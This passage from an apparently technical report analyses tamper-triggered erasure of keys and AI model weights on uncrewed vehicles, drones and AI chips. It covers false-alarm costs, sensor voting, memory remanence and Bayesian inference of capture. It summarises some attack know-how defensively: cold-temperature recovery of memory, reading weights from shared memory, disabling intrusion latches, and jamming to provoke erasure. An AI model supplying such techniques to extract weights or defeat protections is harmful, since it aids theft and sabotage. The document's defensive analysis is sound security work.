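| Optimised | On | Set with fan off | 2.4% | 20% |
| Optimised | On | Reset with fan on | 0% | 23% |

In the first three rows, switching on one fan either causes constant false alarms or, once the researchers raise the threshold, makes the system miss three quarters of the insertions. Optimising the reflectors removes most of that conflict because the signal then hardly depends on the fan, but the system still misses more than a fifth of the insertions. A false-alarm rate of 2.4 percent per reading is also far too high for a device that erases itself. At one reading a second, the first false alarm would come after about 40 seconds on average. The zeros again result from how the researchers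 set the threshold. They left long-term stability to later work.

Neither prototype is ready to protect a vehicle's secrets on its own. The 2021 results are encouraging for a server in a computer room, and the 2025 results show that a designer can reduce a known disturbance without knowing what an attack will look like. But a moving vehicle has many disturbances at once, and they change with the road and the engine.

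### Enclosures for AI chips

The 2025 proposals for AI chips have a different purpose from protecting captured equipment. Petrie and Aarne want AI developers to be able to prove how they use their chips, for instance to other countries under a treaty. Because a chip's owner might try to bypass the checks, a tamper-responsive enclosure would have to permanently disable the chip first. Options include applying a destructive voltage and setting one-way switches built into the chip. If the aim is only to prevent data theft, they would have the device delete all its data and keys. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest deleting model weights and keys when tampering is detected, and mention deleting the key a chip needs to start up.

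Cooling is the main engineering obstacle. An AI chip can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to pass through the enclosure without giving an attacker a way in. If the enclosure wall lies between the chip and its cooler, the wall must be very thin and conduct heat well. If the cooler is also inside, air or liquid has to cross the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through a metal foam whose shape a radio sensor monitors, or keeping the liquid in a closed loop inside the enclosure and exchanging heat at the wall.

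An enclosure around many chips is easier to design, but operators would have to leave failed chips inside or break the seal to replace them. An operator with 10,000 enclosures would also get nearly three false alarms a day if each enclosure gave one every ten years.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for accelerators (specialised chips that run AI models) to protect a model even when someone physically attacks the hardware. Data would arrive encrypted, and only the accelerator would decrypt it. The standard also specifies shielded rack enclosures for the most sensitive systems.

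All of this assumes a data centre with guards, steady power and strong cooling. A field computer usually gives off less heat, which makes it easier to enclose. The capacitive envelope that Garb and colleagues describe is only 0.3 millimetres thick and wraps around a small circuit board. But a field computer may lose power often, and nobody guards it.

Even strong enclosures can be broken. Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of current level 4 devices, although researchers did break an older IBM model. But they think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

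### An opened box is not a captured vehicle

A tamper sensor gives very good evidence of an attack, because almost nobody has a legitimate reason to cut into a sealed module. The device can wait for this evidence because erasing a key takes a fraction of a second. On the Pueblo, the same rule would have meant starting to destroy a cipher machine only when a boarder touched it, which would have been too late.

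But the sensor measures only what happens to the box. An adversary can tow away a drone, load it onto a truck and keep it in a laboratory for a month without producing readings that differ much from those of ordinary transport. The delay between capture and detection is then a month, however fast the circuit is. During that time the adversary can study the sealed device, prepare the attack and choose when to begin.

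An adversary may not need to open the device to use it. A sealed device keeps its keys while it has power, and an enclosure that generates its own key will do so for whoever switches it on. FIPS 140-3 partly addresses this by requiring the device to check each operator's identity at level 3, and to use more than one form of proof at level 4. An unattended vehicle that must restart by itself after a power failure has no operator to check. Unless something else locks the vehicle, its captor can run its model.

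If an attacker defeats the sensor, the trigger never fires, and the owner may not know to replace the keys. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each AI chip regularly send a signal that all is well, and that operators investigate any chip that stops sending it. A technician can inspect a silent machine in a data centre, but not a drone that has gone out of radio range.

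## What false alarms cost

A more sensitive tamper sensor gives more false alarms, and K in the threshold formula is the owner's loss from each one. On a vehicle, K has several parts, and their sizes depend on what the device erased.

A false alarm usually ends the mission, because a scout vehicle has nothing to report without its object-recognition model. If that model also steers the vehicle and no simpler controller takes over, the vehicle endangers people nearby. Someone then has to recover the vehicle and reload the model, which can take days if the only other copy is at a depot. Over time, crews may also come to distrust the mechanism or switch it off.

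### A thousand devices

A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 vehicles with one false trigger per 10,000 vehicle-days would have about 37 false triggers a year, because it accumulates 365,000 vehicle-days annually. Each vehicle would average 27 years between false triggers. If adversaries captured five vehicles a year and the trigger fired each time, only about 12 percent of triggers would come from real captures.

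The trigger prevents 5L of loss a year and causes 36.5K, so it is still worth having if a capture does more than 7.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. It is barely worthwhile at nine times the harm and clearly worthwhile at 99 times.

Repairs and replacements make up a small part of K. If reloading takes two weeks, 37 false alarms a year keep between one and two vehicles out of service on average. If each false alarm ruins the hardware, the owner replaces it in 3.7 percent of the fleet each year. Lost missions probably matter more. If vehicles drive two hours a day and false alarms are spread evenly over time, about three of the 37 would happen on the road. The true number would be higher because heat and vibration are worst during driving.

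Yearly averages also don't show whether false alarms come in clusters. If cold sets the sensors off, most of the year's false alarms may come on the same winter night, when losing thirty vehicles at once would do the owner the most harm.

A unit with 20 of these vehicles has a false alarm about every 16 months and a real capture about once in ten years. Unlike the fleet's headquarters, most soldiers in the unit would therefore know the mechanism only as something that breaks their vehicle.

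The result is the opposite for expendable drones. Suppose a force keeps 1,000 drones in stock and flies ten a day, one in five comes down where the adversary can collect it, and the false-alarm rate is the same.

| | Long-lived vehicles | Expendable drones |
|---|---|---|
| Devices in the fleet | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| False triggers a year | 37 | 37 |
| Captures a year | 5 | 730 |
| Share of triggers that are real | 12% | 95% |
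| Harm per capture above which the trigger pays | 7.3 K | 0.05 K |

The drones' owner should accept a low threshold for destroying them, because almost any harm from a capture outweighs the harm from false alarms. K is also lower for a cheap drone that might not have come back anyway.

A trigger that is nearly always right may still fail to protect the model. If every drone carries the same weights, the adversary needs only one failure to get them. With 730 captures a year, a trigger that works 999 times in 1,000 has a 48 percent chance of working every time. The owner of such a fleet should load only a model whose loss it could accept.

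### What sets devices off by accident

Makers of hardware security modules and card-payment terminals have to warn customers about accidental erasure, so their warnings are good public evidence on it. IBM (2021) tells buyers of its 4769 security module that if a sensor fires through "tampering or accident", the card erases the key it needs to run, leaving the card permanently useless.

Cold can cause false alarms. The 4769 should stay above 1 °C in storage. IBM allows −34 °C only for shipping, and recommends using the original box with foam and bags of insulating gel. Anyone who leaves a card in a parked vehicle in extreme weather should pack it the same way. IBM's *PCI-X Cryptographic Coprocessor (FC 4764; CCIN 4764)* sets tighter limits for an older card, including a shipping minimum of −15 °C and a maximum operating altitude of 7,000 feet. Conditions outside these limits can set off the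 sensors, and a drone could encounter them on an ordinary flight. According to IBM's *4770 Data Sheet*, a newer card's protection is active from the time of manufacture, so the card could erase itself in a warehouse before anyone has used it.

Batteries also cause false alarms. The 4769 erases its keys if both batteries run flat, or if a technician changes them without connecting backup power or inserts the new ones backwards. The 4764 erases them if a metal tool shorts the battery circuit. Entrust's *Physical Security* lists low battery voltage as a tamper event on one of the company's modules.

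Thales' *Security in Operation* describes a module whose battery only keeps the clock running, so the keys are not lost if the battery goes flat. But the module detects tampering only when it is switched on, and it relies on epoxy over its components and on user log-ins to protect the keys.

Payment terminals travel in bags and sit on shop counters, so they are a closer match for field equipment. Bank of America's *SP30 PIN Pad Tamper Error* (2025) lists drops from a great height, a cracked shell, removal of any screw, and extreme heat or cold as causes. PAX's *Why does my terminal say Attacked, Triggered, or PED Tampered?* adds a failing internal battery. *Tampered Device Message*, a help page for terminals that can display "ALL KEYS WERE CLEARED", includes spilled water and a power cut during charging among the incidents customers should report.

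Maintenance also causes false alarms, though designers can largely prevent them. Thales' *HSM Tamper Behavior* explains that a technician can clean the air filter on a Thales network module without triggering a tamper event, but opening the panel behind it to reach the fans triggers one. Entrust's *Physical security of the HSM* describes a better design, which puts the fans and power supplies outside the protected boundary so that technicians can replace them without a tamper event.

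Military radios can lose data through an operator's mistake too, as happened on the EP-3E when someone cut the power to a satellite radio.

These manuals and help pages give causes but no counts, so public data on how often such accidents happen are thin. The nearest thing to a rate comes from EFTPOS Central, a New Zealand supplier of payment terminals. Its *What Does It Mean When an EFTPOS Terminal Has “Tampered”?* (2026) answers "Not usually" to the question of whether a tamper message means that someone tried to break in. The supplier has a reason to reassure its customers and may not recognise a skilled attack, but the answer is plausible because shopkeepers drop terminals far more often than criminals open them.

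An owner could measure the false-trigger rate before relying on the trigger. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one per 10,000 device-days would take about 30,000 device-days without a false trigger, or a month with 1,000 devices. The test would have to include the weather and rough handling that the devices will face in use.

Recovery depends mostly on what the device does when its sensor fires. Terminals from Stripe, a payments company, and WizarPOS, a terminal maker, both erase their payment keys, but only WizarPOS's *Learning Tampered Events* describes a way to recover the same machine. Entrust's *Physical security of the nShield Connect* describes a module whose response is more severe than a lock but less severe than a total loss.

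| Device | Response to a trigger | What the owner must do |
|---|---|---|
| Thales USB module, with its erasure option off | Halts and keeps its keys | Fix the cause, reset the module if told to, and log in again |
| Entrust nShield Connect | Stops cryptographic work and alerts the operator | Reset it to factory settings |
| WizarPOS terminal | Deletes its payment keys and locks | Send the maker a file from the terminal |
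| Stripe card reader | Erases its payment keys | Replace the reader |
| IBM 4769 | Erases the key it needs to run | Replace the card |

If no fault remains, the Thales module could be working again in minutes. Replacing it takes as long as delivery, which could be weeks for a vehicle in the field.

Companies also disagree about what a tamper message means. Adyen's *Tampered* tells merchants to treat one as a security breach. Shift4, another payments company, lets its staff replace a PIN pad without approval if it shows one. This is efficient if nearly all such messages come from damage, but staff would then treat a real attack as a routine replacement. A military workshop that sees seven false alarms for each real one would probably also come to treat alarms as routine.

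Crews may go further and disable the sensor. IBM's 4764 has a connector labelled "External intrusion latch disable", which ships without its jumper. A technician tired of false alarms could easily be tempted to use it. A disabled mechanism produces no false alarms, and its owner may not discover the change until after a capture.

### False alarms that an adversary provokes

An adversary who cannot capture a device may still be able to make it erase itself. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, a proposal for controlling AI with mathematically verified software and hardware, warn that destructive tamper responses risk "becoming a denial-of-service vector", a way for an attacker to put equipment out of action. They also argue that such responses generally make physical attacks less rewarding. That is true for a thief, who gains nothing from an empty device, but a saboteur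 may want the device erased.

How much harm an adversary can do by provoking an erasure depends on what else he could do from the same position. Someone close enough to freeze a casing with an aerosol spray could usually smash it with a hammer, so a trigger that responds to cold gives him little beyond secrecy. He gains much more if he can provoke erasure from a distance or on many devices at once.

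Radio jamming is the clearest example. A jammer normally cuts off a vehicle's communications only while the jammer is on. If vehicles erase their models whenever they lose contact, ten minutes of jamming disables every vehicle in range until somebody reloads it. If 40 vehicles are in range and each takes two weeks to reload, one attack removes 560 vehicle-days of service, more than the hypothetical fleet loses to accidental false alarms in a year.

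Log-ins can create the same weakness. If a module erases its keys after several wrong passwords, anyone who can reach its log-in screen over a network can erase them.

Measures that make an attack harder to hide do not necessarily stop an attacker from setting off the alarm on purpose. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues assume an attacker who can inject a radio signal into the receiver that monitors the inside of the case. Their randomly switched reflectors make it harder for him to hide an attack, but he can set off the alarm without knowing how the reflectors are set, because a disturbed reading is enough.

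Tests can put an upper limit on accidental alarms but not on provoked ones, because the adversary decides how many to provoke. He may even provoke them to prepare for a capture. If the owner responds to a month of unexplained erasures by turning the mechanism off, the next vehicle the adversary takes will still have its secrets. Earlier harmless approaches similarly made the first hour of Pueblo's seizure look ordinary.

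Erasure should not depend solely on a condition that an adversary can create from far away. Jamming may be a good reason to raise a vehicle's alert level, but erasure should require evidence that is at least as hard to produce as the vehicle is to wreck.

### Fewer false alarms, at the price of delay

The owner of the 1,000 long-lived vehicles has three remedies, each of which lengthens the detection delay by a different amount. The percentages are invented.

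| Remedy | Assumption | False erasures a year | Delay added before erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One sensor triggers erasure | 37 | None |
| Vote of three sensors | Two must fire, and 5% of each sensor's false triggers hit all three together | 2 | The wait for a second sensor |
| Cancel window | The crew has 60 seconds and stops 80% of false alarms | 7 | 60 seconds |
| Reversible lock | The device locks at once and erases after 24 hours, and the owner unlocks 95% of falsely locked devices in time | 2 | 24 hours |

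A vote depends on the sensors being independent. If they were completely independent and two had to fire within a minute of each other, the whole fleet would have a false erasure about once in 65,000 years. That figure is not realistic, because a hard knock, a cold night or a failing power supply can disturb several sensors together. If 20 percent of false triggers were shared, instead of 5 percent, the fleet would have seven false erasures a year. Sensors that measure unrelated things, such as light inside the case and the resistance of a mesh, are better than three copies of the same sensor.

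Requiring two of three sensors to agree need not miss more attacks than relying on one. If each sensor independently detects 90 percent of attacks, at least two will respond to 97 percent of them. But an attacker who knows the rule has to silence only two sensors, rather than all three as under the rule Petrie and Aarne suggest, where any sensor can trigger erasure alone.

Requiring two sensors to agree before triggering adds a delay equal to the gap between the fastest sensor and the next. With sensors that respond in 1 millisecond, 50 milliseconds and 2.5 seconds, requiring two adds 49 milliseconds, and requiring all three adds about 2.5 seconds. Adding up the sensors' readings is better than counting votes where the device can do it. By Lorden's formula, combining the readings of three independent sensors of equal quality cuts the delay to a third of a single sensor's for the same false-alarm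 rate.

A cancel window works only if someone can use it in time. On a crewed vehicle, a buzzer and a code may be enough if a captor cannot force the code out of a prisoner or find it written down in the vehicle. With no crew aboard, the operator must cancel by radio, and a lost link that helped cause the alarm also prevents the cancellation. Even in a computer room, administrators need time to learn of the alarm. Thales's network module disconnects first and then alerts administrators within 30 seconds, so a 60-second window could leave them only 30 seconds to decide.

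How long the system can wait before destroying the keys depends on how much longer the adversary needs to reach them. If the sensor detects a drill at the outer wall of a case that takes ten minutes to get through, a minute's wait is safe. If it detects an open lid, the adversary may be seconds from the keys, so there is no time to wait.

A reversible lock stops a device from using its secrets without destroying them. When the temperature or voltage goes slightly out of range, Thales's modules log a warning that clears itself, and when the deviation is larger, they halt. They erase their contents only if the owner has enabled that option, which is off by default on the network model, according to Thales's *Tamper Events*. Tegmark and Omohundro want a similar separation, with a precise rule for when a device should warn its network and when it should delete information, but they leave the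 rule for others to work out.

A lock lowers only part of K. It saves the owner a trip to the depot, but a drone whose vision model locks in flight loses its sight just as it would if the model were erased. A lock denies a captor the use of the device as quickly as erasure would, but it gives a laboratory 24 more hours to attack the secrets inside.

Operators of the drone fleet, which has 730 captures a year, should be wary of all these remedies. Suppose a stricter trigger removes 95 percent of false alarms but misses 10 percent of captures. On the long-lived vehicles, it prevents about 35 false alarms a year and misses half a capture, which is worthwhile unless a capture is at least 69 times as harmful as a false alarm. On the drones, it prevents the same 35 false alarms but misses 73 captures, which is worthwhile only if a capture does less than half the harm of a false alarm.

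For the long-lived vehicles, the remedies work best together. One sensor can lock the device at once, and erasure can follow when a second sensor also triggers or when the 24 hours run out. An adversary who wants to wipe the vehicle by jamming then has to keep jamming for a day.

The timer needs power, though. If the key survives a power cut, a captor can stop the timer by disconnecting the battery. If a power cut erases the key, disconnecting the battery won't help the captor, but a flat battery will also erase the key in a vehicle that nobody has touched.

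## What an onboard AI model must erase, and how fast

A sealed module protects its keys by erasing a few dozen bytes. A vehicle that runs an AI model has to protect the model's weights, which are much larger and exist in more than one copy because an ordinary computer has to decrypt them before it can use them.

### Where the weights are

While the vehicle is off, its model sits in flash storage, which keeps its contents without power. A careful owner encrypts the weights and keeps the model key in a protected part of the main processor or in a sealed module. When the model starts, the computer decrypts the weights into working memory, the fast memory that programs run from. The accelerator then copies the weights into memory on its own chip, one small block at a time, as it uses them.

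Encrypting the storage protects the model only while it is not running. *DeepFreeze* (Won, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on models running on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, with a plug-in Intel accelerator. The software could encrypt the model file, but the Pi had to decrypt it before sending it to the accelerator, so its working memory held a readable copy. The researchers recovered the models' structure completely and their weights with an error rate of 0.04 percent. The recovered models were at most 0.5 percent less accurate than the originals.

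Newer hardware has the same weakness. On Nvidia's Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots and vehicles, the processor and the accelerator share one working memory. In *Tessera*, Naskar (2026) read every byte of the weights of two image-recognition models and a small language model with ordinary administrator rights and without exploiting any software flaw. A captor who gains those rights on a running vehicle can read the weights without opening its case.

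### Erasing a key or overwriting gigabytes

Suppose the model takes up 8 gigabytes and the vehicle has a 256-gigabyte drive that writes 500 megabytes a second. For working memory, the table uses the speed in Naskar's calculations, 22.4 gigabytes a second.

| What the device erases | Amount | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The model key | 32 bytes | A fraction of a second |
| The weights in working memory | 8 GB | 0.36 seconds |
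| The weights in storage | 8 GB | 16 seconds |
| The whole drive | 256 GB | 8.5 minutes |

Sixteen seconds is too long if the trigger is an opened lid. Overwriting may also miss the old data. Flash storage spreads writes across many cells so they wear evenly, and it keeps spare cells that the user cannot address. The July 2025 draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* describes a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical space, of which the user can reach only 900. A command to overwrite a file may put the new data in fresh cells and leave the old weights where they were, so even 8.5 minutes of writing may not erase all the weights.

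Erasing the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, wherever it is on the drive. NIST says this usually takes "a fraction of a second", but sets conditions. The owner must have encrypted the weights before first writing them to the drive, because readable fragments may otherwise survive in its spare cells. The device must also erase every copy of the key, including any that software has left in ordinary files. In the final version of its guidance, released in September, NIST (2025) bases its advice about erasing keys on ISO/IEC 19790, the international standard behind FIPS 140-3.

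For a small model, the speed difference hardly matters. One of Naskar's image-recognition models is 46.8 megabytes, which the same drive could overwrite in a tenth of a second. Erasing the key is still useful because overwriting can miss data in the drive's spare cells.

Erasing the storage key leaves the readable copy in working memory intact, so the device must overwrite that too. The 0.36 seconds in the table is a best case. *CODIC* (2021) simulated a simple processor clearing memory with ordinary writes and found the time prohibitive from 1 gigabyte upwards. It also proposed a mechanism inside the memory chips that cleared 8 gigabytes 553 times faster in simulation. *Dataplant* (2019) proposed memory that wipes itself whenever power returns, taking 9 milliseconds for 4 gigabytes. Both need new memory chips. *PULSAR* (2023) got existing chips from two manufacturers to clear several rows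 of cells at once, but the method failed on all 64 Samsung chips tested. An owner using standard parts should therefore time the overwriting on the actual computer.

### What remains after the power goes

The contents of working memory fade gradually after the power is cut, and more slowly in the cold. *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023) cites an experiment in which a chip at −50 °C kept 99.9 percent of its data for minutes. Won and colleagues recovered 99.96 percent of the Raspberry Pi's memory at −30 °C, 99 percent at −20 °C and 62 percent at −10 °C. A vehicle parked outside in a northern winter can already be nearly that cold.

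Memory on the processor or accelerator chip usually loses its contents faster, but *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (2026) describes a technique that recovered them too. TrustZone, a protected mode on many Arm processors, keeps ordinary programs away from sensitive data but doesn't help here because the standard version does not encrypt working memory (*T-Edge*, 2024).

Errors in a recovered copy of the model protect it only weakly. When Won and colleagues simulated higher error rates, some models lost as much as 70 percent of their accuracy, but retraining without the original training data reduced the loss to under 10 percent. A device that loses power halfway through overwriting may likewise leave a model worth repairing.

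The device therefore needs enough stored energy to finish erasing. If its computer draws 50 watts, overwriting working memory for 0.36 seconds takes 18 joules, which a capacitor can supply. Overwriting the weights in storage takes 800 joules, which calls for a battery. Key erasure has a second advantage, since the device can still do it with very little energy left.

### Encrypting the model while it runs

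If the weights in working memory were also encrypted, the device would have far less to overwrite. Naskar proposes a circuit that decrypts weights only as they enter the accelerator chip, so readable weights exist only in the chip's 2 to 4 megabytes of memory. To stop, the accelerator fetches no more weights, completes the transfers under way, overwrites its own memory and clears the key. Naskar calculates that this takes 5 to 10 microseconds. To resume, the accelerator fetches the key again from a protected store. Naskar designed the sequence for switching between programs, but it would also serve as a quick, reversible lock.

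Naskar projects an overhead of 1.6 percent of memory speed, based on timings from the Xavier, the newer Jetson AGX Orin and an Intel processor, but nobody has built the circuit. The analysis does not cover attacks on the inside of the chip, and the design cannot yet detect tampering with the encrypted weights.

Another approach uses the small secure areas that existing processors already have. *Amulet* (2025) disguises the weights mathematically so that the graphics processor can run the model without holding the originals. Processing takes up to 4.8 times as long as without protection. A vehicle that examined 30 images a second could drop to about six, so at 10 metres a second it would travel 1.6 metres between images instead of 0.3.

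Some designs save time by protecting only part of the model. *TT-SEAL* (Min, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) encrypted between 4.9 and 15.9 percent of the parameters of three compressed image-recognition models. For one of them, this cut decryption from 58 percent of running time on a prototype processor to under 3 percent. An imitation model that an attacker trained using the unencrypted parameters did hardly better than one trained with every parameter encrypted. That is a good result for a commercial product, but the models sorted small pictures into ten classes, and a state laboratory could bring more data and computing power. After a capture, erasing the key would still leave at least 84 percent of the parameters readable. *MirageNet* (2026) notes that partial protection in general depends on the attacker not knowing which weights are disguised. For emergency destruction, the owner should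 encrypt all the weights it wants to keep secret.

Some information can also leak from a running device without anyone opening it, and no tamper trigger covers that. *Researchers demonstrate new technique for stealing AI models* (Shipman, 2024) reports such a leak from a Google chip.

### Why a late trigger can do more harm than with keys

The owner of a captured cipher key can replace it, as US authorities did within 15 hours for nearly all the EP-3E's keys, but the owner of a model has no way to disable copied weights. RAND (2024), writing about the largest commercial models, notes that a thief may be able to work out from the weights the design needed to run them. An enemy who captures a vehicle also gets a computer that runs the model. If the model stays useful for six months, the exposure lasts almost 300 times as long as it did for the EP-3E's keys.

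New keys could not repair all the damage from the loss of Pueblo's cipher machines. According to NSA's *Post Incident Reviews and Damage Assessment*, the agency's director, General Carter, told a House subcommittee in March 1969 that communist codebreakers could use the machines to forecast future American designs and copy some of the engineering. When an AI model is captured, that kind of knowledge is the main loss.

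With the weights, the adversary can run the model for his own purposes or study it to find inputs that fool it, such as a paint pattern that makes a truck look like a shed. Won and colleagues found that inputs built to fool a recovered copy usually fooled the original too. The owner can retrain the model and update the fleet, but a new model trained on similar data may be fooled by some of the same inputs. Research offers little help so far. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 studies of models that run on phones, vehicles and other small devices. About a third of the attack papers dealt with inputs designed to mislead a model, but none of the defence papers did.

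Because every vehicle carries the same weights, capturing one can expose the model on all the others. Giving each vehicle its own key, as Naskar's design does, stops a captor from opening one vehicle's encrypted file with another's key. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) similarly proposes tying weights to one device so that nobody can transfer them. Neither measure helps once the captor has a readable copy of the weights.

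The fleet's size therefore affects the threshold probability. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, and exposing the model does 0.05 units for each vehicle that carries it. With 20 vehicles, the total harm from exposure, L, is 1 and the threshold is 50 percent. With 1,000 vehicles, L is 50 and the threshold is about 2 percent.

The threshold for destruction rises if an adversary may already have the model, because a second copy is worthless to them, while each false alarm still does 1 unit of harm. If the owner of the 1,000 vehicles is 90 percent sure that the adversary has the weights, L falls to 5 and the threshold rises to 17 percent. The owner should then make the trigger less sensitive until a new model is ready, unless a different adversary might capture the next vehicle.

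### When the model is not the main secret

There is less reason to treat the weights as the most valuable thing aboard many field vehicles. Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that models for small devices are deliberately small, and that many are available already trained from public repositories. RAND says that once a model is public, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value. A copy of a recogniser also loses value quickly if its owner retrains the model every few weeks for new vehicles and camouflage.

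This argument is a good one for cheap drones running lightly adapted public models. If erasing the model on a false alarm can bring down the drone, erasure may do more harm than letting the model be captured. The argument is weaker when the owner wants to hide the adaptation itself. A recogniser trained on secret photographs of a new radar reveals that somebody has such photographs, and its performance indicates how good the photographs are.

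An owner can sometimes store the public model unencrypted and the private adaptation in a separate encrypted file. If the adaptation takes up 50 megabytes, the device has far less to overwrite in working memory, as long as the software does not merge the two when it loads them. After an erasure, the vehicle can still see using the public model, though less well.

Mission data may be the most important data to erase. The loss of documents and analysis software from the EP-3E did more damage than the loss of keys. The equivalent data on a field vehicle are its target list, route and recordings. The owner can change the route after a capture, but the adversary will still know which sites the owner was interested in. These files are small, so the vehicle can protect each with its own key and erase them separately. It can erase the target list on weak evidence of a threat if headquarters can send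 the list again.

Recordings are harder to replace because the vehicle may hold the only copy, and erasing that copy loses the results of the mission. The vehicle can instead use a public key, which can lock data but not unlock it, to encrypt recordings as it makes them. The matching private key stays at headquarters, so neither the vehicle nor its captor can read the stored recordings, and the vehicle needs no trigger to erase them.

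### Four responses and how to reverse them

Because each step has its own threshold, a device can begin with the steps that are easiest to undo. The table continues the 8-gigabyte example and assumes the drive can read 2 gigabytes a second.

| Response | What a captor could still attack | What the owner needs to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Lock inference (stop running the model and refuse new requests) | Readable weights in working memory, and the key | An unlock code |
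| Overwrite working memory and the accelerator's memory | The encrypted file and the key | About 4 seconds to reload the model |
| Erase the model key | The encrypted file, plus any readable copy still in memory | Another copy of the key, by radio or from a depot |
| Destroy the storage and processor chips | Fragments, if the destruction is incomplete | A new computer |

A lock alone is the weakest protection because it relies on the device resisting whoever holds it. *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* describes a hacking challenge in which entrants extracted secrets from a chip designed to resist tampering.

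Overwriting memory takes longer than erasing the key but is easier to reverse. On weak evidence of capture, the device should overwrite memory and keep the key, so that a false alarm interrupts the model for only a few seconds. On strong evidence, it should erase the key first, because that step will finish even if the power fails, and then overwrite memory.

The harm from erasing the key on a false alarm depends on how long it takes to replace the key. Suppose a compromise is as bad as losing one vehicle for a year, and ignore the interrupted mission. If headquarters can send the key again within ten minutes, the threshold for erasing it is 0.002 percent. If the vehicle must go to a depot for two weeks, the threshold is 3.7 percent, nearly 2,000 times as high.

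Restoring keys by radio is risky because the vehicle has to keep a separate identity key to unlock the new model key. If a captor holds the vehicle when the request arrives, sending the model key gives the captor the model. Headquarters must check who has the vehicle before it answers. It must also protect its spare key, because anyone who obtains it can read the weights on every drive locked with it.

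Destroying the chips adds little if the device has already erased the key and overwritten its memory. It is useful when storage is damaged and no longer accepts commands, when the owner never encrypted the weights, or when the chip's design is itself secret. However, NIST warns that bending a storage device, cutting it, or shooting a hole through it may leave parts of it readable in a laboratory. Pueblo's crew also had trouble destroying equipment thoroughly with hammers.

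### Keeping the vehicle under control

All four responses stop the model, so if it is steering, something else must take control of the vehicle at once. A simpler program can stop a ground vehicle, land a drone or obey remote steering without recognising objects. It contains nothing secret, so it belongs in storage that the erasure does not touch. The EP-3E's crew made the mistake of destroying the pilots' emergency checklists along with the secret papers.

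The device should confirm that the backup has control before it locks the model. At 10 metres a second, a vehicle whose backup takes two seconds to start travels 20 metres with nothing steering it. A backup already running alongside the model can take over in a small fraction of a second, but it uses some computing power and battery. If the backup does not respond within, say, half a second, the device must either lock the model and risk a crash or wait and risk the model being compromised. The owner should decide in advance which it does, and for a vehicle near people it should normally delay the lock until the vehicle has stopped.

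The backup must also work without a radio link, because the link may already have failed. In that case nobody can steer the vehicle remotely, and the program has to bring it to a safe stop by itself. The vehicle may stop in the open, where an adversary can collect it, so the device should erase the key once the vehicle is stationary if the evidence of capture is still strong.

With this kind of backup, a false alarm leaves a scout vehicle under ordinary remote control instead of wrecking it. This lowers K, so the owner can justify erasing the model on weaker evidence.

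## Which signals should count as capture when no one is aboard

A drone or uncrewed ground vehicle has to infer capture from its own instruments. These can detect at least six events that tend to accompany capture, but all six also happen on ordinary missions.

### What each signal is worth

| Signal | When it comes | Innocent causes | Captures that do not produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Often before anyone can touch the machine | A hill, distance, a failed antenna, jamming aimed at somebody else | The captor leaves the radio working |
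| Lost satellite navigation | At about the same time | Buildings, tunnels, stray radio interference | The adversary sends a false signal that the receiver accepts |
| Hard impact | When the machine hits something, perhaps hours before a search party arrives | Engine failure, a rough landing, a ditch | The machine lands gently |
| Landing or stopping off route | When the machine comes to rest | Wind, a flat battery, an emergency landing | A false navigation signal makes the wrong place register as the right one |
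| Movement without command | When somebody carries or tows the machine away | The owner's recovery team, a steep bank, a river | The captor works on the machine where it lies |
| Opened case | Last, perhaps seconds before the captor reaches the memory | A technician, a casing cracked in a crash | The captor runs the machine without opening it |

The earliest signs of capture are the weakest evidence of it. Satellite-navigation signals are so faint that television towers, laptops and music players can drown them out, according to a researcher quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. The same article cites a 2003 report from Los Alamos National Laboratory on a subtler attack called spoofing. The attacker first sends a false signal that matches the vehicle's true position, then gradually shifts it. The receiver never loses its signal, so a sensor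 that checks only for lost navigation would not detect the attack.

The value of a signal also depends on the machine. A sensor buried beside a road never moves in normal use, so movement is nearly as good evidence of capture as an opened case. Movement is weaker evidence for a truck, because a mechanic might tow it.

A device that only has to erase a key can wait for the later signals if it still has power. If the main computer shuts down after landing and leaves only a motion sensor and a small chip running, which together draw 10 milliwatts, a 5 watt-hour reserve would last about three weeks. A hard impact makes waiting riskier because it may cut the battery cable. It also ends the mission, so erasing the model then loses little more than the time to reload it. A crash therefore justifies erasure on much weaker evidence of capture than a lost link in flight does.

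### Combining the signals

Bayes' rule gives the probability of capture after several signals have come in, and it is simplest to apply using odds. A 1 percent probability is odds of 1 to 99, or one capture for every 99 ordinary missions. Each signal multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the signal's frequency in captures divided by its frequency on ordinary missions. The following example uses invented ratios.

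| Evidence so far | Likelihood ratio | Odds of capture | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| Lost link | 5 | 5 to 99 | 5% |
| Landing off route as well | 20 | 100 to 99 | 50% |
| Opened case as well | 200 | 20,000 to 99 | 99.5% |

The starting probability of capture matters as much as the signals. Over a training range at home, it might be 1 in 10,000, and a lost link followed by an off-route landing would raise it only to 1 percent. Even if the case were then opened, there would still be a one-in-three chance that a technician had found the drone. Planners should therefore set the starting probability for each mission, as they do the route.

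The absence of a signal is also evidence. Suppose 80 percent of captured drones land off route and 4 percent of the others do, which gives the ratio of 20 in the table. A drone that lands where it should is then about a fifth as likely to have been captured as one whose landing place is still unknown. If a drone loses its link on the way, the probability of capture rises to 5 percent, then falls back to 1 percent once it lands at home.

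Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent, so that on ordinary missions a lost link makes an off-route landing no more likely. Jamming breaks that assumption because one jammer can cut the radio link and block satellite navigation together, and a drone that has lost both may well come down in the wrong place. Suppose 100 of 10,000 missions end in capture, and the link fails on 80 percent of those and 16 percent of the rest, which gives the ratio of 5.

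| | Captures with both signals | Other missions with both signals | Probability of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
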